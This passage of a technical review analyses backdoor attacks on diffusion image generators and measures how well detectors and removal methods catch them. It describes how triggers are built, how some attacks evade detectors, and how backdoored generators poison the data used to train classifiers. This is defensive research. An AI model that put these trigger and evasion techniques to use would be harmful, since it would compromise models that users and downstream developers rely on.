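Chen and colleagues pruned a Stable Diffusion 1.5 model that contained SemBD, their backdoor triggered by the meaning of a sentence:

| Share pruned | ASR | FID, clean prompts | CLIP score, clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 23.8 | 25.3 |
| 30% | 97% | 27.3 | 23.2 |
| 40% | 63% | 29.5 | 21.9 |
| 50% | 0% | 47.5 | 17.4 |
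| 70% | 0% | 35.5 | 20.6 |

Pruning half of the model removed the backdoor but doubled the FID. Oddly, pruning 70% did less damage than pruning 50%, so the figures may not be reliable. When Chen and colleagues tested fine-tuning separately, the ASR stayed above 90%. Fine-pruning combines pruning and fine-tuning, and fine-tuning after heavy pruning might have repaired the images.

*Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) tested fine-pruning, which combines pruning with fine-tuning, on a model that generates molecules instead of images. The attack success rate was 95% after pruning 10% of the neurons, 67% after 20% and 54% after 30%. The paper concludes that fine-pruning can't remove the backdoor selectively. But pruning 20% cut the attack's success by about a third while the share of valid molecules stayed at 97%, the same as before pruning. That share fell to 86% when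 30% of the neurons were pruned.

The best evidence that pruning can work comes from Jiang and colleagues, who studied image generators without text prompts. They found that pruning only the deep layers, as classifier defences often do, needed very different settings for different attacks. When they removed individual weights, the backdoors tended to return after fine-tuning, but when they removed whole channels (groups of weights that compute one feature), the backdoors disappeared. One method, which resembles fine-pruning, used no knowledge of the trigger and removed the channels that contributed least to clean pictures. It had to remove 5% to 13% of the channels, and the FID rose by 4 to 9 points. With a reconstructed trigger as a guide, removing 1% to 2% was enough.

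For fixed-image targets, however, Jiang and colleagues counted an output as a success only if its MSE against the target image was below 0.001. The ASR could therefore be zero even if the model still produced blurred copies of the target that a person would recognise.

#### Are the neurons separate?

Lin and colleagues found that the activations of a few neurons stood out early in generation in the model without text prompts, but not in Stable Diffusion. This may help explain why pruning works better on some generators. They examined the first three convolutional layers of the first model (128 neurons each, over 1,000 steps) and two feedforward layers of Stable Diffusion (1,280 neurons each, over 50 steps).

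The two models also had different backdoors, BadDiffusion in the first and DreamBooth in Stable Diffusion, so the difference could come from the text input, the attack or the choice of layers. A fair comparison would use several attacks on each model and the same kind of layer in both. It would also remove the reactive neurons to see whether the backdoor depends on them, since a neuron can react to a trigger without being needed to produce the target.

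Pruning is not dependable on classifiers either. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) found that a pruning defence left one attack on CIFAR-10 with an ASR of 69.9%. When fine-tuning followed the pruning, the ASR of the BadNets backdoor returned to 100%. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey that tests classifier defences, finds that newer methods improve on its fine-pruning baseline less than most papers claim. The failure of pruning on a generator is therefore weak evidence that generators differ from classifiers.

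### Failures of principle and of implementation

A defence fails in principle if it needs information that neither the generator nor its data contains, because more computing or a better optimiser won't supply it. The same defence can fail in principle for one target and only in implementation for another.

| What the defence relies on | Fixed-image target | Object or style target | Change in how often something appears |
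|---|---|---|---|
| A complete list of targets | Not available, but a search for similar outputs can replace it | Not available, except for a known set of classes | Not available |
| An answer that survives blending | Available, if image similarity replaces entropy | No use, because clean prompts are consistent too | No use, because the outputs stay varied |
| Outliers within a label | Duplicates can replace them, if the defender has the data | Available when pictures and captions disagree | Often absent, because pictures and captions agree |
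| Separate neurons | Probably available in models without text prompts | Unclear | Unclear |

Backdoors that produce a fixed image cause classifier defences the fewest problems in principle, because every successful output is the same and a defender can look for that sameness without knowing the picture. ANP's problems are mostly in its implementation, at least on BadDiffusion, since other pruning methods removed the same backdoor. For text-to-image models, it is still unclear whether pruning fails in principle or because of how it is implemented. SemBD's backdoor survived until pruning had badly damaged the pictures, but one attack isn't enough to tell whether the backdoor shares neurons with normal generation or the defender removed the wrong ones.

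## Defences rebuilt for generators, and the targets each can catch

Classifier defences transfer poorly to generators, so researchers have built new ones that look for unusual starting noise, pictures that hardly vary, odd activity inside the network, or pictures that don't match their prompts. Detectors that examine the finished picture work only if the target changes it in the way they were built to detect. Detectors that examine the network's internals depend more on the trigger and how the attacker planted it, so they can catch several kinds of target but still miss a particular attack.

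### Unusual starting noise

If the trigger is in the starting noise, a defender can test that noise. DisDet, a detector described by Wang and colleagues, compares its statistics with those of ordinary noise. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and the average of that many standard normal draws has a standard deviation of about 0.018. A grey box that adds 0.5 to 588 of the values (14 × 14 pixels in three colours) would raise the average by 0.096, more than five standard deviations. The test requires no assumptions about the target, but it is only useful when somebody other than the user supplies the noise.

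Elijah and TERD, both from 2024, try to recover the trigger from the model, so the defender needs no triggered input. In an attack like the one with the eyeglasses, the model learns to remove the trigger along with the noise. Adding the trigger to the input therefore shifts the network's output by something that resembles the trigger. Elijah searches for a pattern δ with this property, roughly

E[ε_θ(ε + δ)] ≈ λδ

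where ε_θ is the network's noise prediction, E the average over ordinary noise ε, and λ a constant. If the search suggests a backdoor, Elijah retrains the model until the recovered pattern no longer shifts its outputs. TERD makes a rough estimate of the trigger from random noise and refines it over several denoising steps. It then measures how far the recovered trigger moves the noise from its normal distribution, which gives one test for models and another for inputs.

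According to Lin and colleagues, both methods mainly target BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion. TrojDiff can make a model produce whole classes of pictures, so recovering a trigger this way does not require a fixed target. Diff-Cleanse makes a narrower assumption, because it searches for a trigger that makes the outputs resemble one another.

In 2022, Chou and colleagues proposed a much simpler defence, which is to clip the picture during sampling. After each denoising step, the program resets any pixel value outside the normal range to the nearest limit. Generation from triggered noise can pass through such values, and clipping them can keep it from reaching the target. The method worked against their own attack, but it does not carry over directly to Stable Diffusion, which denoises a compressed version of the picture whose values have no natural limits.

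Researchers working on invisible noise triggers report that these triggers defeat clipping, Elijah and adversarial neuron pruning (ANP). ANP's failure is the least surprising, since it had already done badly against visible triggers. Elijah's failure seems to follow from its assumption that there is a single pattern δ to recover, because one kind of invisible trigger changes with every use. A faint trigger may also shift the network's output too little for Elijah's search to find it. Testing the noise directly, for example by measuring its variance, could still work in some cases.

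None of these defences helps when the trigger is in the prompt, because the starting noise is then perfectly ordinary.

### Similar pictures from altered prompts

UFID scores a prompt by the average similarity between pictures generated from altered versions of it:

score = 2 / (N(N − 1)) · Σ sim(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where N is the number of pictures and the sum covers each pair once. A high score counts as evidence of a backdoor, and a small set of clean prompts determines how high is too high. UFID needs no access to the model's internals, which makes it suitable for models that users reach only through a web service.

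Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BlackMirror*, measured these scores for several attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Attack | Target | Clean prompts | Triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | Fixed image | 0.817 | 0.945 |
| Rickrolling | Object | 0.799 | 0.931 |
| BadT2I | Object | 0.748 | 0.757 |
| BadT2I | Patch | 0.748 | 0.767 |
| BadT2I | Style | 0.748 | 0.764 |
| Rickrolling | Style | 0.799 | 0.806 |

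Under UFID, the fixed-image target stands out clearly, while most of the others barely differ from clean prompts. The exception is Rickrolling's object attack, which discards nearly the whole prompt, so altering the prompt hardly changes the picture. UFID depends on how much the outputs vary, which the target type only roughly predicts.

A defence can also alter the prompt without comparing any pictures. Lin and colleagues include a method that replaces words with synonyms, translates the prompt into Spanish, converts look-alike characters to Latin ones or introduces small typing errors. This is meant to break the trigger before it reaches the model, whatever the target. It should stop a trigger such as a Cyrillic "o", but probably not SemBD, whose trigger is the meaning of a whole sentence.

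### Merged attention maps and unusual neurons

T2IShield, from 2024, uses the cross-attention maps that show where each word influences the picture. In a normal picture of a dog beside a tree, the maps for "dog" and "tree" cover different areas. In some backdoored models, a trigger makes the maps for all the words look alike, which the developers of T2IShield call assimilation. One version of the detector measures how far the maps differ from their average:

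F = (1/L) · Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ − M̄‖

where Mᵢ is the map for word i, M̄ the average map and L the number of words. An unusually low F suggests a trigger. A more elaborate version compares the covariances of the maps.

Lin and colleagues plotted the maps for two attacks. The maps merged for VillanDiffusion's text version, which has a fixed image as its target. This is expected, since every word then contributes to the same picture regardless of its meaning. For EvilEdit, which replaces one object, the maps for different words remained distinct. The researchers suggest that such a precise target has little influence on the rest of the prompt. A more detailed check might still catch EvilEdit, because the map for "dog" would lie over a cat.

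NaviT2I (2025) looks for a word with too much influence on the network. It masks the words of a prompt one at a time and records how much the neurons' activity changes early in generation. It then adjusts for how much the masking changed the prompt's meaning, since removing a word like "dog" should change the activity a great deal. Removing an invisible character should change almost nothing, so if it changes a lot, the character is probably a trigger. The method doesn't depend on what the target is, but it does assume that the trigger is confined to one word or a few and that it acts early.

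### A mismatch between the prompt and the picture

A backdoor usually makes the picture differ from what the user asked for, so the simplest defence is to compute the CLIP score between the prompt and the picture and flag low scores. In the tests by Li and colleagues, a backdoor that produces a fixed image reduced the average score from 0.292 to 0.198, and EvilEdit reduced it from 0.317 to 0.277. BadT2I's black-and-white style, which rarely contradicts the prompt, reduced it only from 0.321 to 0.319.

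BlackMirror compares the prompt with the picture item by item, in two steps. For example, the prompt might be "a beautiful cat near a wooden fence", with "beautiful cat" as the trigger, and the picture might show a zebra, a fence and a tree.

1. A language model lists the objects in the prompt. A vision-language model lists the objects in the picture several times, and the program keeps those that appear in at least half of the lists. The fence is in both the prompt and the picture, so it counts as safe. The zebra and the tree are new, and the cat is lost.
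2. The program removes safe objects from the prompt at random and generates five more pictures. For each one, it asks the vision-language model whether the picture contains a zebra, a tree or a cat.

The model's preference for "yes" over "no" gives a confidence between 0 and 1. For a new object, the program averages the confidence that it is present across the five pictures. For a lost object, it averages the confidence that it is absent. It flags the prompt if any average exceeds 0.999. The zebra should appear in all five pictures, while the tree may appear in only two, which would bring its average below the threshold. The program uses similar questions to check for patches and styles.

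The second step is essential because clean pictures also contain things that the prompt didn't mention, such as the grass, sky or tree in a picture of a cat near a fence. When Li and colleagues removed this step, BlackMirror flagged every clean prompt in seven of the eight attack settings and 44% in the eighth, an average of 93%. With the second step, the average was 15%.

BlackMirror's performance also depends heavily on the exact threshold. With BadT2I's dog-to-cat attack, a threshold of 0.5 produced false alarms on half of the clean prompts. At 0.999, BlackMirror caught about 90% of the triggered prompts, with false alarms on 14% of the clean ones. At 0.9999, the false alarm rate was the same, but BlackMirror caught only 50% of the triggered prompts. Li and colleagues chose 0.999 after seeing such results, so a defender facing an unknown attack might do somewhat worse.

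### Eight attacks, five detectors

To compare detectors, Li and colleagues had a language model write 200 prompts for each attack and added the trigger to half of them. They scored detection with three related figures. Recall is the share of triggered prompts that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are triggered. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

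If half the prompts contain the trigger, a program that flags every prompt has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67%. An F1 near 67% on such a test is therefore poor.

The table gives F1 for each detector, and the last column gives BlackMirror's false-alarm rate, the share of clean prompts it flags. Of the five detectors, only T2IShield and NaviT2I need access to the model's internals.

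| Attack | Target | UFID | T2IShield | NaviT2I | CLIP similarity | BlackMirror | BlackMirror's false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | Fixed image | 91 | 89 | 87 | 76 | 80 | 28% |
| Rickrolling | Object | 95 | 70 | 92 | 83 | 98 | 4% |
| Textual inversion | Object | 63 | 70 | 92 | 83 | 98 | 0% |
| EvilEdit | Object | 61 | 43 | 69 | 74 | 86 | 10% |
| BadT2I | Object | 67 | 44 | 87 | 56 | 87 | 14% |
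| BadT2I | Patch | 69 | 22 | 93 | 50 | 91 | 16% |
| Rickrolling | Style | 63 | 36 | 89 | 65 | 91 | 20% |
| BadT2I | Style | 71 | 6 | 88 | 38 | 86 | 28% |
| Average | | 72 | 47 | 87 | 66 | 89 | 15% |

UFID and T2IShield perform largely as their assumptions predict. Both catch backdoors that produce a fixed image, and UFID does so without flagging any clean prompts. On patches, styles and most objects, UFID scores about as well as a program that flags every prompt, and T2IShield scores worse. UFID's reported score of 95 for Rickrolling is probably an error, since the precision and recall in the same table give 89. UFID also flagged 60% of clean prompts in that test.

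CLIP similarity works best when the target contradicts the prompt. It scores between 74 and 83 on three of the four object attacks, but 38 on BadT2I's style attack. Its average score is 66, which is no better than flagging everything would score.

NaviT2I is an exception to the claim that a detector's success depends on the target. It scores 87 to 93 on fixed images, patches, styles and three of the object attacks, and drops to 69 only on EvilEdit. This is probably because EvilEdit's trigger, "beautiful cat", is an ordinary phrase whose words should influence the picture even without a backdoor. NaviT2I's average is only two points below BlackMirror's, and it has fewer false alarms (9% against 15%). BlackMirror's main advantage is that it works without access to the model.

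BlackMirror is the only one of the five to score at least 80 on every attack. Its weakest result is for the fixed image, the easiest target for UFID. BlackMirror caught every triggered prompt in that test, but false alarms lowered its score. The test prompts describe cluttered scenes, such as a counter covered in utensils and spice jars, and a model can easily leave out one of several objects each time. The paper's text gives a false-alarm rate below 5% on object attacks, but its table gives 14% for BadT2I and 10% for EvilEdit.

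These percentages are less precise than they look. All of BlackMirror's figures fit counts out of 50 prompts rather than 200. For EvilEdit, they match 18 of 21 triggered prompts and 3 of 29 clean ones. The two groups differ in size because a triggered prompt counts as clean if a vision-language model finds no target in the picture. If there were only 29 clean prompts, the 95% Wilson interval for EvilEdit's false-alarm rate is 4% to 26%. On this reading, all eight settings together give 33 false alarms in 216 clean prompts, with an interval of 11% to 21%.

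#### A second set of targets

Li and colleagues repeated the test with other targets. UFID had a higher F1 on EvilEdit (79) than on a fixed image (74). This apparent exception to the pattern may be due to the mix of prompts, which also affects F1. The EvilEdit figures fit a test with 35 triggered prompts and 15 clean ones, for which flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 82. The fixed-image test seems to have had equal numbers, for which flagging every prompt would give 67. UFID therefore did slightly better than flagging everything on the fixed image and slightly worse on EvilEdit.

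Its advantage on the fixed image was still small. It caught 96% of the triggered prompts but also flagged 66% of the clean ones, though it had flagged no clean prompts in the first test. Even with a suitable target, a defence evidently needs the right threshold.

BlackMirror averaged 88 on the new targets, with 11% false alarms. But it caught only 52% of the triggered prompts in one attack, which replaces motorbikes with bicycles. The vision-language model may not reliably tell motorbikes from bicycles, especially since the target in that test is the word "bike", which can mean either.

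#### Targets that BlackMirror would miss

The test leaves out backdoors that change only how often something appears. BlackMirror would probably miss the attack by Naseh and colleagues that makes dark-skinned doctors appear more often when a prompt contains both "doctor" and "reading". Because the doctor is in both the prompt and the picture, the first step marks it as safe. The second step may then delete the word "doctor", which is half of the trigger.

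Even if BlackMirror did list skin colour as a new feature, it would need to find that feature in essentially all five extra pictures. At the measured rate of 80.8%, five independent pictures would all show a dark-skinned doctor in only

0.808⁵ ≈ 34%

of cases, and at a rate of 60% the figure would be 8%. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these backdoors, but it would also flag many of the model's ordinary habits.

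### Detectors that follow the denoising

Three detectors from 2026 monitor how the model generates an image instead of examining the finished image. All three learn what is normal for clean prompts and flag departures from it, so none needs an example of a backdoor.

Wang and colleagues compare the network's noise predictions at neighbouring steps. If ε̂ₜ is the prediction at step t, the detector computes

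TNCₜ = MSE(ε̂ₜ, ε̂ₜ₋₁)

and flags the prompt if the value at any of the later-numbered steps, which come first in generation, exceeds μₜ + kₜσₜ. Here μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation for 500 clean prompts, and kₜ varies between 2.5 and 6. The reasoning is that a trigger diverts generation towards the target and makes the predictions jump. An auditor needs only a log of the predictions, so the company that runs the model can keep its weights private.

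The limits have to be fairly loose because the detector checks many steps. If it checked 30 independent steps with normally distributed values and set every kₜ to 2.5, about 17% of clean prompts would exceed at least one limit. Setting every kₜ to 3 would reduce this to 4%.

*Scaling Exposes the Trigger* disturbs the cross-attention layers and measures the reaction. It multiplies the attention scores S by a factor λ before the softmax and compares the result with the normal output:

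D(λ) = MSE(softmax(λS)V, softmax(S)V)

The detector uses scaling factors λ from 0.2 to 20 during the first five denoising steps. A small network learns the usual reactions to 1,000 clean prompts and flags any prompt whose reactions fall outside that range. The paper proves that clean and triggered prompts separate for λ close to 1, but only if their average sensitivities to scaling differ. Experiments have to show whether they do differ and what happens at factors as large as 20.

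*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* summarises the attention maps, the partly denoised picture and the predicted noise at each denoising step in a vector rₜ, and trains a network to predict rₜ₊₁ from rₜ. The detector computes the mean squared error of this prediction, averages it over short stretches of the process and takes the largest average. It can also locate a trigger by replacing each word of a suspicious prompt with words like "the" or "of" and checking which replacement lowers the error.

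These papers report AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen triggered prompt as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gives 100%. AUROC does not depend on the share of triggered prompts or on a threshold. The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5. The first two papers tested two versions of T2IShield, and the table gives the covariance version's results from both papers.

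| Tested by | Detector | VillanDiffusion (fixed image) | BadT2I | EvilEdit (object) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* | UFID | 99.9 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
| | T2IShield | 96.1 | 99.8 | 45.0 |
| | NaviT2I | 99.5 | 99.9 | 70.8 |
| | Attention scaling | 99.6 | 99.9 | 83.4 |
| Wang and colleagues | UFID | 98.0 | 45.2 | 49.5 |
| | T2IShield | 85.9 | 51.4 | 50.1 |
| | NaviT2I | 100 | 95.4 | 74.8 |
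| | Noise consistency | 100 | 96.7 | 80.4 |
| *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* | UFID | Not tested | 71.4 | 62.2 |
| | T2IShield | Not tested | 84.6 | 85.8 |
| | NaviT2I | Not tested | 96.9 | 95.5 |
| | Normal dynamics | Not tested | 99.2 | 98.6 |

Every detector does well on the fixed image, and in the first two papers every method except UFID, new or old, has its worst result in the table on EvilEdit. Scores for the same detector otherwise vary widely between papers. T2IShield scores 99.8, 51.4 or 84.6 on BadT2I, depending on who tested it, and NaviT2I scores over 20 points higher on EvilEdit in the last paper than in the other two. The prompts may explain some of this, because the last paper took them from a collection of users' own prompts and the others mostly used COCO captions. Given this variation, normal dynamics, at 98.6, would not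 necessarily beat attention scaling, at 83.4, in the same test.

The EvilEdit test in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* has another problem. The clean prompts were random COCO captions, but every triggered prompt was about a cat. A detector could have scored well by telling cat prompts from other prompts, without detecting the backdoor. A fairer test would use cat prompts for both groups and add "beautiful" only to the triggered ones.

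An attack designed to hide its trigger can completely mislead some detectors. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* also tested IBA, an attack that uses a sentence structure as its trigger and is designed to leave few traces in the network. T2IShield's AUROC was 5.5, far below the 50 expected from guessing, because it usually scored triggered prompts as more normal than clean ones. Reversing its rule would have given 94.5, but a defender could not know in advance to do this. Attention scaling had an AUROC of 92.9 on IBA but classified only 64.9% of the prompts correctly. Its scores ranked the prompts well, but the threshold it had learned from clean prompts was in the wrong place.

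That limit also seems sensitive to the number of clean training prompts. The average AUROC was 95.1 with 1,000 prompts, but 61.8 with 800 and 44.5 with 1,200. The paper suggests that extra prompts widen the range of reactions that count as normal, but this can't easily explain why the score rose to 70.1 with 1,500. The 95.1 may depend partly on a lucky choice of settings.

A more practical weakness of noise consistency is its sensitivity to the guidance scale, which controls how strictly the model follows the prompt and which users can adjust in many image programs. Wang and colleagues found that detection got worse when the scale differed from the one they had used for the clean baseline. An auditor can fix this by preparing a baseline for each setting. Wang and colleagues also tried an attack that trains the model to keep neighbouring predictions similar, which made detection harder but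 noticeably damaged the pictures.

#### Newer generators

Results on larger models are mixed. On Stable Diffusion XL, noise consistency kept an AUROC of 96.6 against BadT2I with a single-token trigger but fell to 65.3 against EvilEdit. Normal dynamics scored between 97.0 and 99.0 against all five attacks in its own test, including 98.7 against EvilEdit.

Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 replace the earlier network design with a transformer. For Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, Wang and colleagues changed noise consistency to compare partly denoised pictures instead of noise predictions. It then had an AUROC of 83.0 for BadT2I with a single-token trigger and 92.1 with a sentence trigger, while NaviT2I did no better than guessing. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, normal dynamics scored 92.7 on Rickrolling, compared with 82.5 for NaviT2I and 40.1 for UFID. Neither paper compared object, patch and style targets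 on these models, so it is still unknown whether the pattern by target type holds there.

### When one prompt in 10,000 has a trigger

In these tests, about half of the prompts contained a trigger. In normal use, hardly any would. Suppose an image service receives a million prompts and one in 10,000 contains a trigger. BlackMirror's average recall is 95.4% and its average false-alarm rate is 15.1%, so it would produce

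- 95 correct alarms, from 100 triggered prompts
- about 150,900 false alarms, from 999,900 clean prompts.

The same detector would raise nearly 1,600 false alarms for each correct one. Its precision would be 0.06%, and its F1 would fall from 89% to about 0.1%.

For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 10,500. Nobody could confirm such a low rate with 50 or even 200 prompts. The upper end of the Wilson interval would fall that low only after about 40,000 clean prompts with no false alarms. BlackMirror takes about 25 seconds per prompt on the hardware Li and colleagues used, so the test would take nearly 12 days.

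Running the detector again on flagged prompts might not help much either. A second run would remove many of the false alarms that come from chance, but others come from details the model regularly adds, such as a saucer under every cup. These pass BlackMirror's second step because they are stable.

Whether 15% is acceptable depends on what happens to flagged prompts. A service that refused them all would turn away about one customer request in seven, while one that sent them to a different model would only pay for the extra images. An auditor checking a model for a backdoor can also miss it, because the detector can find a backdoor only when a prompt triggers it. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, a random sample of 10,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one such prompt, and checking the whole sample with BlackMirror would take about three days.

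### Scoring the removal of a backdoor

A method that removes a backdoor should lower the attack success rate (ASR) without making the model worse. Papers usually report the fall in ASR together with the change in FID on clean prompts. Both are necessary, since a ruined model can have an ASR of zero.

Wang and colleagues add a second FID, for triggered prompts. Both their FIDs compare the repaired model's pictures with those of a clean reference model. The table shows their results for an EvilEdit backdoor that turns a dog into a zebra. REFACT and UCE are existing methods for editing what a model associates with a phrase, and TNC-Detox is the removal method Wang and colleagues propose.

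| Model | ASR | FID, clean prompts | FID, triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, no repair | 46.8% | 36.3 | 134.5 |
| REFACT | 37.3% | 36.8 | 148.3 |
| UCE | 0.6% | 112.4 | 116.1 |
| TNC-Detox | 4.0% | 44.4 | 60.1 |

UCE is the best of the three by ASR alone, but it tripled the FID on clean prompts, and its FID on triggered prompts is still high. It links the trigger phrase "beautiful dog" to an empty text, so the zebra disappears but the dog doesn't return. A preservation rate extended to include the dog would show this more directly than FID. REFACT left clean pictures almost unchanged but barely weakened the backdoor. TNC-Detox removed most of the backdoor but raised the FID on clean prompts by eight points, an increase a user might or might not notice.

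TNC-Detox starts from one prompt that the detector has flagged. A language model writes 100 longer versions that keep the original wording, so the trigger stays in even though nobody knows what it is. The reference model and the backdoored model each draw a picture for every version. The program then trains the backdoored model on the loss

L = ‖ε̂(x_ref) − ε‖² + 0.1 · cos(ε̂(x_ref), ε̂(x_bad))

where x_ref and x_bad are noisy versions of the two pictures, ε is the noise added to x_ref, and ε̂ is the model's prediction given the triggered prompt. The first part teaches the model to denoise the clean picture correctly. The second penalises it for predicting similar noise for both pictures, which breaks up the route to the target. Training covers only the part of the denoising process where the detector found anomalies, the first 60% for EvilEdit. It takes 50 training steps, or about three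 minutes on one A100 graphics processor.

Restricting the training to those steps helps. Spreading the same amount of training over the whole process lowered the ASR only to 10.2% and gave a slightly worse FID on clean prompts, at 48.1.

The main test gave TNC-Detox a large advantage because the reference model was Stable Diffusion 1.4, the clean version of the model under repair. A user who had the clean model could use it instead. The method makes more sense for a company that has customised a backdoored model and wants to keep its changes. Wang and colleagues came closer to that situation when they repaired Stable Diffusion XL, again using Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the reference. In either case, the repair can begin only after someone enters a triggered prompt and the detector catches it.

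## When a backdoored generator supplies or acts as a classifier

Some people use an image generator only to make training data for a classifier, and they hardly look at the pictures. An attacker who backdoors that generator can keep the pictures plausible and do the harm later, when the classifier assigns a wrong label. An evaluator then has to measure the attack's success by counting the classifier's labels, as with an ordinary classifier backdoor, although the attacker tampered only with a diffusion model.

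### A faint pattern in correctly labelled pictures

*Data-Chain Backdoor* describes a generator that adds a faint pattern to its pictures of one class, such as golf balls. The prompt needs only the class name, not a secret word. The user correctly labels the pictures "golf ball" and trains a classifier on them. The classifier learns to treat the pattern, which is the generator's payload, as a sign of golf balls. The pattern then serves as the classifier's trigger, because the attacker can add it to a photograph of something else and get the label "golf ball".

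The researchers trained generators from scratch on CIFAR-10, adding the pattern to every training image of one class. They then trained classifiers on equal numbers of real and generated pictures, so about 5% of each classifier's training set carried the pattern. They compared five patterns designed for attacks on classifiers. SIG and LC are fairly simple, and the other three depend on finer detail.

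| Pattern | Generator's FID | Classifier's clean accuracy | ASR, pattern from the generator | ASR, pattern added to real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.03 | 94.5% | Not reported | Not reported |
| SIG | 9.47 | 94.2% | 99.6% | 96.8% |
| LC | 9.11 | 94.4% | 72.2% | 67.3% |
| Narcissus | 9.01 | 94.2% | 63.3% | 98.8% |
| COMBAT | 8.99 | 94.3% | 75.0% | 97.7% |
| U-COMBAT | 9.13 | 94.2% | 79.8% | 97.7% |

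A classifier trained only on the real images had a clean accuracy of 93.8%. Even the backdoored generators improved on this, so the user would have no reason to complain about either model.

FID is almost useless for predicting the harm. When the researchers put the LC pattern on only half of the class's training images, the generator's FID was 9.12 and the classifier's ASR was 14.1%. The U-COMBAT generator in the table had nearly the same FID, 9.13, but the ASR was 79.8%. The Inception Score changed more, from 10.03 for the clean generator to 16.01 with SIG, although the paper describes the scores as close. Higher scores normally count as better, so a user would probably welcome the increase.

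The finer patterns lost much of their effect because generators tend to smooth away small details. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) also found that most attacks with correct labels weakened when combined with generated training data.

Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 was harder. A first attempt with COMBAT on ten ImageNet classes produced an ASR of only 2.5% and an FID of 79.2. The pattern had leaked into pictures of other classes, which spoiled them and made the classifier less likely to associate the pattern with golf balls. False activation therefore undermined the attack's effectiveness as well as its stealth. After changes to the pattern and the training, the ASR rose to 46.5% and the FID fell to 24.8, close to the 23.1 of a clean fine-tuned model. The classifier's clean accuracy was 85.2%, compared with 86.5% without the backdoor. SIG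 reached an ASR of 63.7%, with an FID of 25.2 and a clean accuracy of 84.8%. These success rates are somewhat inflated because the patterns were stronger in the test than in training. For COMBAT, the strength was 25/255 in the test and 10/255 in training.

They also ran Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning on the classifiers trained with these fine-tuned generators. Neural Cleanse flagged neither pattern, and no amount of pruning gave both a low ASR and high clean accuracy. Neural Cleanse could search all ten labels, so it probably failed because these faint patterns, like the spread-out trigger described earlier, do not resemble a small patch. The shortcut to the target label may also be too weak to stand out, since the ASR was 46.5%.

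### Misspelled prompts and wrong labels

*Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model* (Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues, 2026) presents Eidolon, an attack that makes the user supply false labels. The trigger in the prompt can be a common typing error, such as "ct" for "cat". A user who makes that error gets a picture of a dog with a patterned patch and labels it "cat", the class they wanted. A classifier trained on such pictures learns to associate the patch with cats.

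A careful user might check the labels with a vision-language model, so the attacker designs the patch to fool one. The supplement to *Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model* reports that BLIP, one such model, accepted the labels on 97.2% of 180 triggered pictures, compared with 0.5% for an ordinary patch. Evaluators use similar models to score generators, and these could record the dog as a correct response to a request for a cat. When the researchers designed the patch using a smaller CLIP model, BLIP accepted only 34.8%, so a second, different model might catch pictures that fool the first.

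The main experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and twelve classifier designs across three datasets. Each classifier was trained on a small set of real images and a larger set of generated ones. On CIFAR-10, adding the generated images raised the clean accuracy of a small network, ResNet-20, from 80.0% to 83.0%, and the ASR was 99.1%. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy rose from 40.3% to 49.2%. The ASR was 94.7% on the nine classes, out of a hundred, that the attacker had used as victims, and 83.9% over all classes. For another network, VGG16, the ASR was 94.7% on those nine classes and 69.9% over all classes.

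The attack needs few triggered prompts. The ASR was 50.3% when one prompt in 200 contained a trigger (about 50 of the 10,000 generated CIFAR-10 pictures) and 94.2% when one in 50 did. Under the assumptions used earlier for rare false activation, changing one picture in 200 would raise the FID by only about 0.5.

Al Nahian and colleagues report FIDs of 16.8 for CIFAR-10, 13.8 for CIFAR-100 and 8.3 for TinyImageNet, a set of small ImageNet pictures. These FIDs measure the difference between the backdoored generator's pictures and the clean generator's, so they can't be compared with those in *Data-Chain Backdoor*. Without the FID between two batches from the same clean generator as a baseline, it is hard to tell how much the attack changed the pictures.

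A defence called ZIP uses a clean diffusion model to purify each picture before classification. In tests, it reduced the attack success rate from 99.8% to 18.7%, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 85.6% to 52.6%. This loss is far larger than the accuracy gained from the generated pictures.

### Three measurements of one attack

Aiken and colleagues measured the generator's FID, how often its pictures carried the payload, and the ASR of classifiers trained on those pictures. The payload was a magenta square, chosen because a program can easily find it. The "wrong class" version adds the square to the attack described earlier, in which a request for one class sometimes produces a picture of another. In the "same class" version, the picture shows the requested class, and the square is the only change. The datasets include GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, and CALISA, the researchers'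 own collection of Canadian and American signs.

| Dataset and version | Change in FID | Victim-class pictures with the square | ASR | ASR, clean classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wrong class | +0.22 | 28.5% | 90.6% | 11.6% |
| CIFAR-10, same class | +0.19 | 8.8% | 96.5% | 11.6% |
| GTSRB, same class | −1.00 | 11.5% | 28.4% | 3.9% |
| CALISA, wrong class | −0.33 | 2.7% | 100% | 2.5% |
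| CALISA, wrong class, faster sampler | −0.12 | 3.9% | 53.8% | 0.7% |

The FID hardly changed, and in three of the five rows it improved. The payload rate was also a poor guide to the harm. For CALISA, the researchers generated 1,000 pictures per class, so a rate of 2.7% means about 27 pictures with the square, which were enough for an ASR of 100%. The faster sampler produced about 39, but the ASR was only 53.8%. The clean classifier's ASR of 11.6% on CIFAR-10 may mean that the count included images of the target class.

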